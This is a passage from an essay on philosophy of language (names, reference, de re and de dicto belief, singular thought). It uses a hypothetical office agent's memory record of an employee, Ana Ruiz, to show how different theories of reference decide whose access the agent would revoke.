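# Reference and singular thought in language-model agents

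## Thinking about one particular thing, and the parts of a language-model agent

Reference is the relation between a word, or some other representation, and the thing it is about. The name "Lisbon", for example, refers to a city in Portugal. Philosophers of language study what makes this relation hold. Philosophers of mind study a related topic, singular thought, which is thought about one particular thing, regardless of which descriptions it fits. Both topics now matter in practice because of language-model agents. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, and usually with a store of notes, so that its outputs cause actions such as sending a message or deleting a file. When an agent deletes a file, it acts on a representation that may be about that particular file, about whichever file fits its notes, or about nothing.

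### Singular and descriptive thoughts

Suppose a stranger is sitting across the table from you and you think, "This person looks tired." Your thought is about that person even if you are wrong about their age, job and nationality. This is a singular thought. If you instead think, "The inventor of the wheel must have been pleased," your thought is about whoever invented the wheel, and if a dozen people did so independently, it is about no one of them in particular. This is a descriptive thought, meaning that it is about whichever thing fits a description. A phrase like "the inventor of the wheel", which picks out whatever uniquely fits it, is a definite description.

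The difference is easy to miss, because a descriptive thought can also concern exactly one individual. Goodman and Genone, in *Mental Files and Singular Thought*, write out two thoughts about Barack Obama's birthplace:

- ∃x [44th president(x) ∧ ∀y (44th president(y) → x = y) ∧ born in America(x)]
- born in America(Barack Obama)

The upper formula means that there is exactly one 44th president and that this person was born in America. Obama makes it true, but only by meeting the condition. The lower formula contains a term that stands for Obama himself.

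One way to tell such thoughts apart is to ask whether each would be true if the facts were different. García-Carpintero (2014), in *Singular Thought*, takes the sentence "the first Spaniard to win the Tour de France was born in Cuenca". It is false, because the first Spanish winner, Bahamontes, came from Toledo. If Ocaña, the second Spanish winner, who came from Cuenca, had won before him, the sentence would have been true. But "Bahamontes was born in Cuenca" would still have been false, because its truth depends only on where Bahamontes was born.

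Theorists disagree about what makes a thought singular. On an older definition, a singular thought has the object itself as part of its content, which rules out singular thoughts about things that do not exist. Kent Bach proposed in 1987 that a singular thought gets its object through a real relation to it, such as a causal one, rather than through a description that the object satisfies. To give all sides a common starting point, Goodman and Genone define a singular thought as one that involves thinking of an object "but not merely as the possessor of certain properties". This leaves open whether the thinker needs some contact with the object and whether the object has to exist. They admit that the definition is purely negative, so anyone who believes in singular thought still has to explain what the other way of thinking is.

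A descriptive thought, such as one about the inventor of the wheel, is directed at one person through a general condition, so Goodman and Genone class it with general thoughts. Geirsson's *Reclaiming Russellian Singular Thoughts* begins with a simpler contrast, between thoughts about my brother and thoughts about brothers in general.

### Two readings of a belief report

A related distinction concerns the sentences people use to report thoughts. "I want a sloop" may mean that there is a certain sloop I want. More likely it means that any sloop would do, and what I want is, as Quine put it in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), "mere relief from slooplessness". "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" has the same two readings:

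- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)
- Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)

On the upper reading, Ralph suspects a particular person of being a spy. Philosophers call this reading *de re*, "about the thing". On the lower reading, Ralph merely believes that spies exist, as most people do. They call this reading *de dicto*, "about what is said".

Quine then showed that de re reports cause trouble. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in suspicious circumstances and believes he is a spy. Ralph also knows vaguely of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach and believes is not a spy. Ralph doesn't know that they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. So Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, and also that he is not. Quine accepted both reports but denied that they make Ralph's beliefs contradictory, because Ralph does not believe of anyone that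 he both is and is not a spy. An agent with two records for one customer, under two names, can end up in much the same position.

The opposite problem arises when one report fits two different states of mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, Sally works out on general grounds that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that anyone there must be happy. Brenda watches that person, Bill, from her hotel window and sees that he is delighted. Both believe that the person at Disneyland is happy, but intuitively only Brenda believes of Bill that he is happy.

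Philosophers disagree about how closely the form of a report matches the kind of thought it attributes. Goodman and Genone warn that a de dicto report can truthfully attribute a singular thought, and a de re report a descriptive one. García-Carpintero cites a stricter principle from John Hawthorne and David Manley, on which a true de re report always requires a singular thought. Openshaw, in *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports*, argues that one can accept this kind of link and still hold that singular thought requires contact with the object, though many philosophers suppose otherwise.

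Someone judging an agent can mistake their own reference to a particular thing for the agent's. When an engineer reads a log and says "the agent thinks Ana is in Lisbon", the engineer is the one who picks out Ana, and the agent's own state may be more like Sally's. Writers on artificial agents also use "de re" and "de dicto" in their own ways. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (2025) describes an autopilot as aware of a conference attendee de re and of a police car de dicto. It distinguishes reference to an object from reference to a designator, an expression that stands for the object.

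### Three questions about one name

Suppose an agent sends a message containing the sentence "Ana Ruiz is based in Lisbon". We can ask whether the words refer to Ana Ruiz, whether the agent refers to her by using them, and whether the agent has a singular thought about her. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, though people often confuse them.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) ask whether the words a model produces refer, and set aside whether the model itself does (speaker reference). They imagine ants whose trail through the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. Luke's message is false, since Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano, while the ants' trail is about nobody. Mandelkern and Linzen ask which of the two a model's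 output resembles.

Speaker reference can differ from the reference of the words. Suppose someone sees Marta across the office, mistakes her for Ana, and says, "Ana is working late." The name refers to Ana, but the speaker is talking about Marta. A mail-merge script is a more extreme case. When it prints "Dear Ana Ruiz" at the top of a letter, those words refer to Ana, but nobody would say the script refers to anyone.

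Whether an agent is more like the script or the speaker depends partly on whether it has intentions. Some defences of reference in language models do not require them. According to Millière and Buckner's survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Koch holds in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a model's words can refer even though the model has no mental states. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) find cases that are harder to explain without attributing to the model attitudes of its own.

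A person can have a singular thought about something without knowing its name, as with the stranger across the table. It is more contentious whether using a name is enough to have such a thought. *On the supposed connection between proper names and singular thought* (2018) describes it as orthodoxy that taking part in communication with a name enables a person to have singular thoughts about whoever or whatever the name refers to. The paper argues that defenders of this thesis have failed to explain how such thoughts arise.

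There is also a prior question of whether an agent has thoughts at all. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of accounts, and points to agents whose memories are text files of sentences about what they have observed and what they want. It concedes that some functionalists who tie belief to how human psychology works may disagree. Even they can ask the more modest question of whether an agent's record remains about the same individual while the descriptions in it change.

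### Where an agent holds information about someone

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and tracks the task's state. Together, the model and the harness give an agent four places to hold information about an individual.

The **trained weights** are the numbers on the connections of the model's neural network. Millière and Buckner explain that training adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Further training uses sample conversations and human rankings. Whatever the model has absorbed about Obama is in the weights, but not in an entry under his name that someone could look up. The weights normally stay fixed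 while the agent works.

The **context window** is the text and other input that the model can process at one time. User messages, tool results and the model's own reasoning accumulate there until the window is full or the extra text adds cost without helping (He 2026, *Context Engineering for AI Agents*). A mechanism called attention lets the model link words within the window. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention links "it" to "class". It can link "her" to "Ana Ruiz" in the same way.

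Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that a model's recall becomes less accurate as its context window fills. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and the agent continues from the summary. The guide notes that a summary can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. A name is easily lost. If the summary keeps "the contract owner" but drops "Ana Ruiz", the agent continues with only a description of her.

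The **memory store** consists of records outside the model, which the harness places in the context window when the agent needs them. Anthropic describes a Claude agent playing Pokémon that keeps tallies over thousands of game steps and continues from its own notes after its context resets. The harness returns a note's text without the conversation that led to it, unless the designers made the store keep a link to that conversation.

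**Identifiers passed to tools.** An identifier is a string that a database or other system assigns to one item, such as an account number. In a typical example from Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, an agent searches for a user by the name "jane", then sends a message to user 12345. The article recommends calling the input `user_id` rather than `user`, because `user_id` is less ambiguous. But models handle names better than arbitrary codes, and Anthropic found that replacing such codes with meaningful words made Claude more precise at retrieval. The agent therefore tends to work with names and has to look up the identifiers that other systems use, and if several users are called Jane, it can pick the wrong one.

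Identifiers also differ in how reliably they keep referring to the same thing. Anthropic's guide to context groups file paths, stored queries and web links as "lightweight identifiers". But a stored query returns whatever matches it when it runs, so it behaves like a definite description. A file path leads to whatever file is currently at that location. An account number usually stays with one account, but the account is distinct from the person who holds it.

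### The case of Ana Ruiz

Suppose a company runs an office agent with access to mail, the staff directory and the permissions system. Ana Ruiz writes to it several times over the spring, about a logo she is designing, meeting rooms in Lisbon, and a clause in a contract she manages with a client, Hartley. The agent builds a record from her messages that reads "Ana Ruiz, designer, Lisbon, owner of the Hartley contract". In June a manager writes that Ana Ruiz is leaving and that the agent should revoke her access. The agent fetches the record, searches the directory for her name, gets a single result with the account number 4471, and passes that number to the tool that revokes access.

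| Place | What it holds about Ana |
| --- | --- |
| Trained weights | Nothing about her, only general patterns for Spanish and Portuguese names, designers, Lisbon |
| Context window | The manager's message, the record once the agent has fetched it, the search result |
| Memory store | The one-line record |
| Identifiers | 4471 |

In the basic case, the company has one Ana Ruiz, every item in the record is true, the account is hers, and she loses access as intended. A descriptive reading of the record leads to the same account, so this success is no evidence that the record was about her in the singular way.

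The readings give different results once a fact changes. Suppose Ana hands the Hartley contract to Marta two days before the manager writes, and nobody updates the record. If the record is singular, it is still about Ana and now contains a mistake. If it is about whoever fits all of it, it is about nobody. And if the agent looks up the account by the phrase "owner of the Hartley contract", Marta loses her access. The manager's wording could be ambiguous in the same way. An instruction to revoke "the Hartley owner's access" might concern Ana in particular or whoever holds the contract, just as someone who wants a sloop may or may not have a particular boat in mind.

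Before running any test, an evaluator who has to judge what such a record is about needs to decide what makes a name refer to its bearer and what a singular thought requires beyond the use of a name. The same log can pass under one answer and fail under another. The next step is to find out whether the model learned the name in training, or the agent coined it or first encountered its bearer while acting. The evaluator can then test whether the model tracks an individual or a description, search the stored records for entries that mix two people, and check that the name has a bearer at all. If any of these checks reveals a failure, the evaluator should trace it into the agent's plans and actions, then choose safeguards based on where it would do damage.

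## Deciding what fixes the bearer of a name

The bearer of a name is the person or thing that the name refers to. Philosophers have two main accounts of what makes someone the bearer. On description theories, the bearer of "Ana Ruiz" is whoever fits the information that a speaker connects with the name. On causal theories, it is the person to whom someone first gave the name, provided that a history of use leads from that occasion to the speaker. Both accounts usually pick out the same person if the information is correct, but their results differ when some of the information a speaker has, or an agent's record contains, is wrong.

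### Names as descriptions

Gottlob Frege's 1892 version grew out of a puzzle about identity. "Hesperus" names Venus as it appears in the evening, and "Phosphorus" names Venus as it appears in the morning. Anyone can tell that Hesperus is Hesperus, but it took observation to find out that Hesperus is Phosphorus. This difference is hard to explain if a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence. Frege concluded that a name also has a sense, which is a way of presenting the bearer, and that the sense determines the bearer. His example of a sense for "Aristotle" was "the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great", and he accepted that different speakers may attach different senses to the same name.

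Bertrand Russell treated ordinary names as abbreviated descriptions. Saul Kripke's 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*, illustrate this with the sentence "Aristotle was fond of dogs". If "Aristotle" is short for "the last great philosopher of antiquity", the sentence means that exactly one person was last among the great philosophers of antiquity, and that any such person was fond of dogs. Nothing in this analysis stands for Aristotle himself, so on Russell's view a thought expressed with his name is descriptive.

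A single description is a fragile basis for a name. If historians found that someone else had taught Alexander, few people would conclude that "Aristotle" had referred to that other tutor all along. In 1958 John Searle therefore tied each name to a cluster of descriptions, of which the bearer has to fit only enough. Kripke turns this into a rule for a speaker A who uses a name X. Take all the properties that A believes X to have, and give each one a weight. Then:

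- If exactly one object has a weighted majority of these properties, that object is the bearer of X.
- If no single object wins this vote, X has no bearer.

Kripke compares the properties to shareholders, some of whom own more stock than others and some of whom have no vote. He notes that a complete theory would need a rule for weighting the properties. Software that matches customer records works in much the same way. It compares names, addresses and dates of birth, adds up the weights of those that agree, and links two records when the total passes a threshold.

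The cluster of descriptions can give the meaning of the name, or it can only fix who the bearer is. Kripke illustrates the difference with the metre. Suppose someone introduces "one metre" as a name for the length of a certain stick at a certain time. The stick fixes which length the phrase refers to, but the phrase does not mean "the length of the stick", because the stick would have been longer than a metre if someone had heated it. Frege and Russell wanted descriptions to do both, but a more cautious descriptivist can claim only that they fix the bearer.

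### Kripke's arguments against descriptions

The modal argument, so called because it concerns what might have been, is aimed at descriptions as meanings:

1. If "Aristotle" means a cluster of descriptions, then Aristotle could not have lacked all the properties in the cluster. Searle accepted this consequence.
2. But Aristotle might have gone into some other line of work and done none of the things that people now credit him with. In describing that possibility, we still use "Aristotle" for him.
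3. So the name does not mean the cluster.

Kripke calls a name a rigid designator, an expression that designates the same object in every possible situation in which the object exists. "Nixon" is rigid because nobody else could have been Nixon. "The US President in 1970" is not rigid, because it designates Nixon but would have designated Humphrey if Humphrey had won the election.

A descriptivist can reply that "the teacher of Alexander might not have taught Alexander" also has a true reading, on which the description picks out the man and we then ask what might have happened to him. Perhaps names are descriptions that we always read this way. Kripke answers that "Aristotle was fond of dogs" contains no "might", so there is only one way to read a description in it. We can still ask whether the sentence would have been true if history had gone differently, and the answer depends on whether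 that same man would have liked dogs. Holton (2005) lists another possible reply, which is to choose a description that picks out the same man across possibilities, such as "the person who *actually* taught Alexander".

These replies matter less for judging an agent than for a theory of meaning. Whose account an agent should close depends on who bears the name, and Kripke grants that the modal argument does not count against the claim that descriptions fix the bearer, though his other arguments do.

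One objection to the cluster rule is that people can use a name without knowing enough to single out its bearer. Most people who use the name "Cicero" could tell you only that he was a famous Roman orator, and they don't suppose he was the only one. Someone who has picked up the name "Feynman" may know only that he is "a physicist or something", which is equally true of Murray Gell-Mann. Under the cluster rule, "Feynman" then has no bearer when this person uses it, because the description doesn't fit just one person. Kripke thinks the person clearly still uses it as a name for Feynman.

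Extra information doesn't always fix this. Many people who identify Einstein as the discoverer of the theory of relativity can identify that theory only as Einstein's. Kripke therefore requires that the properties in the vote not depend on the reference they are supposed to explain. "The man I call Einstein" also fails this requirement. A description that relies on other people's usage can meet it. For example, "whoever the staff directory lists as Ana Ruiz" is not circular, though it doesn't single anyone out if the directory lists two people by that name.

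The argument from error is the best known. Suppose most people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Now imagine that a man called Schmidt did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. Schmidt is then the one person who fits the description, so by the cluster rule, everyone who knows only this about "Gödel" has been referring to Schmidt. Kripke replies that they have not. In a real case, many people know the mathematician Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms, which Kripke had heard Dedekind discovered first. Those people have a false belief about Peano, and they have not been talking about Dedekind.

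One repair is to change the description to "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". Kripke objects that if experts have exposed the fraud, this description picks out Schmidt, but a speaker who hasn't heard still has a false belief about Gödel. He also objects that the description is circular if everyone uses it to fix the name's bearer, because they would all be attributing the proof to whomever they attribute it to, which doesn't identify anyone.

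P. F. Strawson suggested that one speaker may borrow a reference from another, as in "the man Jones calls Cicero". This avoids the circle, but it relies on the speaker's memory of where the name came from. Kripke imagines someone who learned "Cicero" from people discussing the orator but later misremembers getting it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. On Strawson's proposal, this speaker refers to the spy. Kripke holds that the actual source determines the referent. The same question arises when an agent's record lists the wrong source for its information.

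### How a name travels

In Kripke's own account, a name begins with an "initial baptism". Someone points at a baby or a star and names it, or introduces a name and fixes its reference by a description, as the astronomer Leverrier perhaps did when he named Neptune as the cause of certain disturbances in the orbits of other planets. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on, and each must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to my pet aardvark, my use of the name is still causally linked to the emperor, but not in the right way to refer to him. A speaker at the end of the chain can refer to the bearer with few beliefs about him, or mostly false ones, and without remembering where they heard the name.

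Kripke offers this as a better picture, not a full theory, because it takes the intention to keep the same reference for granted and so does not explain reference in other terms. He also doubts that a chain is always enough. In his example, a teacher wants a name for the first man to square the circle and tells his pupils it was George Smith, which happens to be his next-door neighbour's name. Kripke is not sure that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour. When a developer fills a test record with a colleague's name, an evaluator has the same reason to doubt that the name in the record refers to the colleague.

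Gareth Evans, an early critic, thought the picture made reference too easy. Sainsbury's *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* (2025) discusses a case in which someone in a pub overhears a conversation about a man called Louis and asks, "What did Louis do then?" The people talking mean Louis XIII. Evans sees little point in saying that the newcomer refers to that French king, since nothing the newcomer is prepared to say or do relates him to one Louis in particular. Sainsbury answers that the newcomer intends to refer to whoever the others were referring to, and that nothing stops him from succeeding. He may not know which Louis that is, but this gap in his knowledge about the name doesn't prevent him from using it. An agent that copies a name from a long email thread is in much the same position, if we can credit it with an intention to follow the thread's usage. Whether a language model inherits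 such chains from its training text is a separate dispute.

### The Madagascar problem

Evans's main objection, from 1973, is that a name can change its bearer without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and thought it named an island. This is a problem for the simple causal account because everyone in the chain can satisfy Kripke's condition. Polo means to use the name as the sailors did, his readers mean to use it as he did, and so on. The chain leads back to the mainland, yet "Madagascar" now refers to the island. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, Evans agreed with Kripke that a correct account needs a causal component, and objected only to a causal theory without amendments. He proposed that a name refers to the individual that is the dominant causal source of the information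 speakers connect with it. The information need not be true of that individual. People's false belief about Gödel comes from Gödel's conduct, so on this account "Gödel" still refers to him and not to Schmidt.

Kripke replies in the addenda to *Naming and Necessity* that names are social tools, and that a present intention to refer to a given thing can override a distant link to earlier usage. He admits that he has not worked out the distinction this requires between intending to use a name for a certain object and believing that the object is the only one with some property. John Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar Revisited*, uses the distinction between de re and de dicto intentions and beliefs to explain how Madagascar differs from Gödel. Sailors who land on the island and call it "Madagascar" mean that very island, whereas someone who knows only that Gödel proved a theorem has no such intention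 toward Schmidt.

Causal theorists disagree about when the switch happens. According to Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michael Devitt holds that every use of a name with an object in mind either reinforces the old reference or weakens it, and that the reference shifts once enough uses favor a new object. Michaelson objects that this brings back a voting scheme, which causal theorists had hoped to abandon along with the cluster theory. Devitt's view also implies that the first sailors on the island would have kept saying false things about the mainland for months.

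Michaelson proposes that a person can baptise something by accident, and that what happens later determines whether a use was a baptism or just a mistake. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on *Heebie Jeebies* count as the first scat singing only because a style grew out of them. Similarly, a sailor's mistaken use of "Madagascar" can turn out to have started a new practice. Michaelson accepts that for a while such a sailor may take part in both the old practice and the new one, so there is no simple answer to what the name refers to.

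This may be right about the history of place names, but the standard is awkward for an evaluator to apply. Suppose an agent has an "Ana Ruiz" record and mistakenly consults it whenever it deals with a particular colleague of hers. The first use is a mistake, but after a year, with other systems relying on the record, the name in that store may well have become a name for the colleague. On Michaelson's view, someone who reads the log on the first day may be unable to tell whether the use is a mistake or a baptism.

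### A description that mentions the chain

In the 1980s Fred Kroon and David Lewis defended causal descriptivism. They argued that Kripke had refuted only theories that use certain kinds of description, chiefly of famous deeds. A descriptivist can turn Kripke's own account into a description, so that the bearer of "Gödel" is the person at the origin of the chain through which I got the name. Gödel fits this description whether or not he proved anything. Feynman fits the corresponding description even if the speaker knows almost nothing about him.

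Kripke anticipated something like this. He credits Robert Nozick with the observation that if anyone states the conditions for being the bearer of a name without using the notion of reference, the bearer automatically fits the description "whatever meets those conditions". Kripke says this would trivially fulfil the description theory. His own account wouldn't fulfil it even trivially, since it is loose and relies on an intention about reference. If someone filled the gaps, the resulting description would occur only to speakers who had mastered a complicated theory, and nobody gives it when asked who Napoleon was.

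Causal descriptivists can answer that the knowledge is implicit. Frank Jackson argues that ordinary people who hear the story of Gödel and Schmidt for the first time can say whom the name refers to, so they must have some grasp of the rule they are applying. Causal descriptivists can also explain why the chain matters by saying that speakers intend to follow it. The causal theorist can reply that people judge whether sentences are grammatical without thinking in terms of linguistic theory. The causal theorist can also argue that if a suitable chain has to exist before the description fits anyone, the description adds nothing to the chain.

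It is hard to find a case where this dispute affects who the bearer is for human speakers, but it might for agents. Suppose the harness deletes the conversation from which an agent took a name. On Kripke's account, the stored name can keep its bearer because the causal chain did run through that conversation. Causal descriptivism also requires something in the agent that serves as the description. A disposition to return to the source message when someone asks who Ana Ruiz is would be a good candidate, but an agent that treats its record as complete may have no such disposition.

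### What the speaker means and what the words refer to

In 1966 Keith Donnellan distinguished two uses of definite descriptions. A detective who finds Smith's body and says "Smith's murderer is insane" means whoever killed Smith, which Donnellan calls the attributive use. Now suppose Jones is on trial for the murder and behaving strangely in the dock, and a spectator says the same sentence. The spectator is talking about Jones, and on Donnellan's view refers to him even if he is innocent. Donnellan calls this the referential use.

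Kripke explains such cases by separating speaker's reference from the reference of the words. On his view, the person who mistook Marta for Ana did in a sense refer to Marta, but the mistake did not make the name "Ana" ambiguous. In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), he imagines a community whose language works exactly as Russell thought English does. Its speakers would still mistake one person for another and use descriptions to talk about people who don't fit them. So when English speakers do this, it is no evidence that English descriptions have a second meaning. Devitt and others have answered that the referential use of descriptions is so regular that it looks like a convention of the language rather than a series of individual mistakes.

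Kripke argues that the distinction can't rescue description theories of names. On the proposal he rejects, "Gödel" abbreviates a referential description, which can pick out Gödel even if he doesn't fit it. Kripke replies that speakers usually withdraw such a description once they learn that it is false. If the fraud came to light, people would stop calling Gödel the author of the theorem, but they would still call him Gödel.

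### An experiment on intuitions about Gödel

Much of this argument depends on what seems obvious about imaginary cases. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues tested whether the same judgments seem obvious to everyone. They suspected that Westerners would be more likely than East Asians to use causal history to decide who a name refers to, because earlier research had found a similar difference in how the two groups classify and explain things.

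The participants were 31 Western undergraduates at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese undergraduates at the University of Hong Kong, all of whom read the materials in English. Each student read two stories modelled on Kripke's Gödel case and two modelled on his Jonah case, in which the stories people tell about the prophet are true of nobody. In one of the Gödel stories, John has heard only that Gödel proved the incompleteness theorem, which Schmidt actually proved. Students had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the theorem or the person who got hold of the manuscript. Each answer that agreed with Kripke scored one point, so a student could score from 0 to 2 on each pair of stories.

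| Stories | Western students, mean (SD) | Chinese students, mean (SD) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gödel | 1.13 (0.88) | 0.63 (0.84) | Significant, p < 0.05 |
| Jonah | 1.23 (0.96) | 1.32 (0.76) | Not significant |

An earlier pilot with different Gödel-style stories found a wider gap, 1.42 against 0.65. The difference between the groups got most of the attention, but the main study's averages also show a split within each group. The Western students agreed with Kripke on only a little over half of the Gödel stories, and the Chinese students on just under a third.

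Several critics replied that the question was ambiguous. "Talking about" might concern speaker's reference, and Kripke himself allows that someone who says "Gödel" may in some sense be referring to whoever proved the theorem. Machery and colleagues had conceded in the original paper that the two groups might have understood the question differently. Participants may also have been unsure whether to answer from John's point of view or from that of the narrator, who knows about the fraud. When later experimenters specified the point of view, Western participants tended to side with Kripke, while most East Asian participants still gave the opposite answer. Ambiguity may therefore explain some of the disagreement among Westerners, but it doesn't seem to explain the difference between the groups.

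Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, accepts that the finding, if correct, would be a good contribution, since it would show which claims about reference are most robust. But he points out that the Gödel case is only one of Kripke's many arguments. The experiment did not test the argument from ignorance, for example, and it found no cultural difference in the Jonah case. Machery, Mallon and colleagues later replied to Devitt and other critics that most of the criticisms missed their point. In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues argue that philosophers should stop drawing philosophical conclusions from a theory of reference, because intuitions vary both between cultures and within them.

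Two people may therefore read the same agent log correctly and still disagree about whom a name refers to. They would do better to agree on a standard in advance, based on what the name is used for. For example, an office that uses names to pass instructions between people has good reason to want a name to keep referring to the same person even when someone has wrong information about that person.

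### Ben and the Hartley contract

Suppose Ana Ruiz, a paralegal in Madrid, wrote to the agent about the logo because she was checking a trademark, about meeting rooms in Lisbon because some lawyers were visiting, and about the Hartley contract because she was reviewing a clause. The agent misunderstood all of these messages and used them to build the record "Ana Ruiz, designer, Lisbon, owner of the Hartley contract". By coincidence, all three descriptions are true of Ben, who has never written to the agent. In June the manager asks the agent to revoke Ana Ruiz's access.

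If the cluster rule counts having the name "Ana Ruiz" as a fourth property and weights all four equally, Ben has three of the four and the record is about him. Suppose instead that the name has weight *w* and the other properties each have weight 1, for a total of *w* + 3. Ben has a majority if *w* is below 3, and Ana has one if *w* is above 3. If *w* is exactly 3, neither has a majority and the record is about nobody. A small change in *w* near 3 can therefore change which employee the record is about, and the theory gives no principled way to set *w*.

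| Standard | Whom the record is about | Whose access goes, if the agent acts on that person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cluster rule, equal weights | Ben | Ben's |
| Cluster rule, name outweighs the rest | Ana | Ana's |
| Kripke's chain | Ana, who signed the messages | Ana's |
| Evans's dominant source | Ana, whose conduct the agent misread | Ana's |
| Causal descriptivism | Ana, if the agent would defer to the source | Ana's |

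The manager knows Ana well and has mostly true beliefs about her, so "Ana Ruiz" in the manager's message refers to Ana on any of these theories. On the equal-weights verdict, the manager and the agent would then be using the same name for different people in a single exchange, even though the agent took the name from Ana's own signature. This odd result is a strong reason to prefer a causal standard here.

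The way the agent looks up the account determines whose access it revokes. If it searches for the name, it finds account 4471, which is Ana's, and the false descriptions do no harm. If it searches for the designer in Lisbon who owns the Hartley contract, it finds Ben and locks him out. An evaluator who holds the causal standard would say the record was about Ana and contained three mistakes, so the repair is to correct the descriptions. An evaluator who holds the cluster rule with equal weights would say the record was about Ben under the wrong name, and changing the name would give the company an accurate record of Ben but erase the only trace of Ana.

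Kripke's account allows some records to refer by description. He grants that a speaker can decide to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem, and that the speaker then refers to Schmidt. Similarly, if the designers of the memory store had set up an entry labelled "Hartley lead" for whoever owns the contract, that entry would be about Ben on Kripke's account too.

The manager could also misdescribe the person they mean. Suppose the manager wrongly believes that Ana, rather than Ben, owns the Hartley contract and writes, "Revoke the Hartley owner's access." On Donnellan's view, the manager has used the description referentially and it refers to Ana. On Kripke's view, the description refers to Ben, although the manager refers to Ana. Both views agree that the manager has Ana in mind, but an agent that goes by the words alone will revoke Ben's access.

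## Deciding what a singular thought requires beyond a name

A speaker can use a name to refer to someone they know almost nothing about. In Kripke's example, a speaker who can say only that Feynman is a physicist still refers to him by using the name "Feynman". Philosophers disagree about whether such a speaker also has a singular thought about Feynman. Some require direct awareness of the person or object, others accept weaker kinds of contact, and a few require no contact. An agent that has just read the name "Ana Ruiz" in an email meets some of these standards but not others.

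### Why a name may not be enough

*Singular Reference Without Singular Thought* argues against many philosophers' assumption that whatever enables you to refer to a thing by name also enables you to have singular thoughts about it. A chain of uses of a name may lead back to someone who saw a baby and named her. That person's way of thinking about the baby depended on seeing her, and using the name doesn't give other people that perception. The paper concludes that we have singular thoughts only about things we perceive or remember perceiving, so everyone further along the chain has to think of the name's bearer by description.

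Robin Jeshion starts from the same premise but rejects any requirement of contact. As Sawyer (2012) reports the argument in *Cognitivism*, if people can pass on singular thoughts by using names, and they can't pass on perception, then singular thought doesn't require perception anywhere in its history. Both sides agree that using a name doesn't pass on perception, but they disagree about whether hearing a name gives someone a singular thought.

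Two invented names provide a more direct test. Gareth Evans stipulated that "Julius" names whoever invented the zip, and David Kaplan stipulated that "Newman 1" names the first child born in the 22nd century. Both names are rigid designators in Kripke's sense.

Evans denied that his stipulation gave anyone a new thought. Recanati's *Singular Thought: in Defence of Acquaintance* (2009) sets out Evans's argument that beliefs differ only if they rest on different evidence or lead to different expectations, actions and further beliefs. Someone who accepts "Julius was clever" is in the same state, in all these respects, as someone who accepts "The inventor of the zip was clever". Keith Donnellan gave a related argument about Leverrier's naming of Neptune. If the name alone had given Leverrier singular thoughts, he could have learned something about that very planet (that it causes the disturbances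 in Uranus's orbit, if any planet does) just by stipulating a name.

Kaplan held that names extend what we can think. He argued that if someone had predicted Aristotle's birth and named him a year in advance, "Aristotle" would still have worked as names usually do. This view, that stipulating a name is enough for singular thought, is called semantic instrumentalism and has few defenders.

Evans's criterion is easy to apply to software. Suppose an agent's notes use the label "Customer Zero" for whoever files the first complaint next year. If replacing the label with that description everywhere would change nothing the agent infers or does, the label adds nothing. But it could start to add something once the agent attaches other information to it.

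### Russell's acquaintance

Bertrand Russell held that a singular thought requires direct awareness of its object, which he called acquaintance. At first he thought that ordinary objects could meet this standard, and he told Frege in a letter that Mont Blanc itself is part of what we know when we know its height. Recanati explains why he had to give this up. A climber who doesn't realise she is looking at Mont Blanc might judge the mountain in front of her to be under 4,000 metres, while also believing that Mont Blanc is 4,000 metres high. If her beliefs contain only the mountain and its height, she believes and disbelieves the same thing without having made a logical error.

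Russell concluded that she is thinking only of "the mountain I see" and "the mountain called Mont Blanc". The same reasoning applies to anything a person could fail to recognise. This leaves only sense data (such as a patch of colour in one's visual field), universals (general properties such as redness) and perhaps oneself as things a person can think about directly. On this view, only Bismarck could have a singular thought about Bismarck.

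Recanati replies that the climber thinks of one mountain in two ways, neither of which has to be a description. One is by seeing it, and the other is through information stored under its name. This removes Russell's reason for the short list, which hardly anyone defends today. An agent can always fail to notice that two records concern the same customer, so it would fail Russell's standard for every person and file, as would the people who built it.

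### Evans on knowing which thing it is

Evans kept part of Russell's demand, holding that to think about a thing, you have to know which thing it is. *Singular Representation* (Openshaw 2018) describes Evans's requirement as having a conception that would enable the thinker to tell the object apart from all other things. A material object's location at a given time ultimately distinguishes it from others of its kind. You don't need to know the location already. If you hear a beetle gnawing inside a beam, you can think about that beetle because you are able to track it down.

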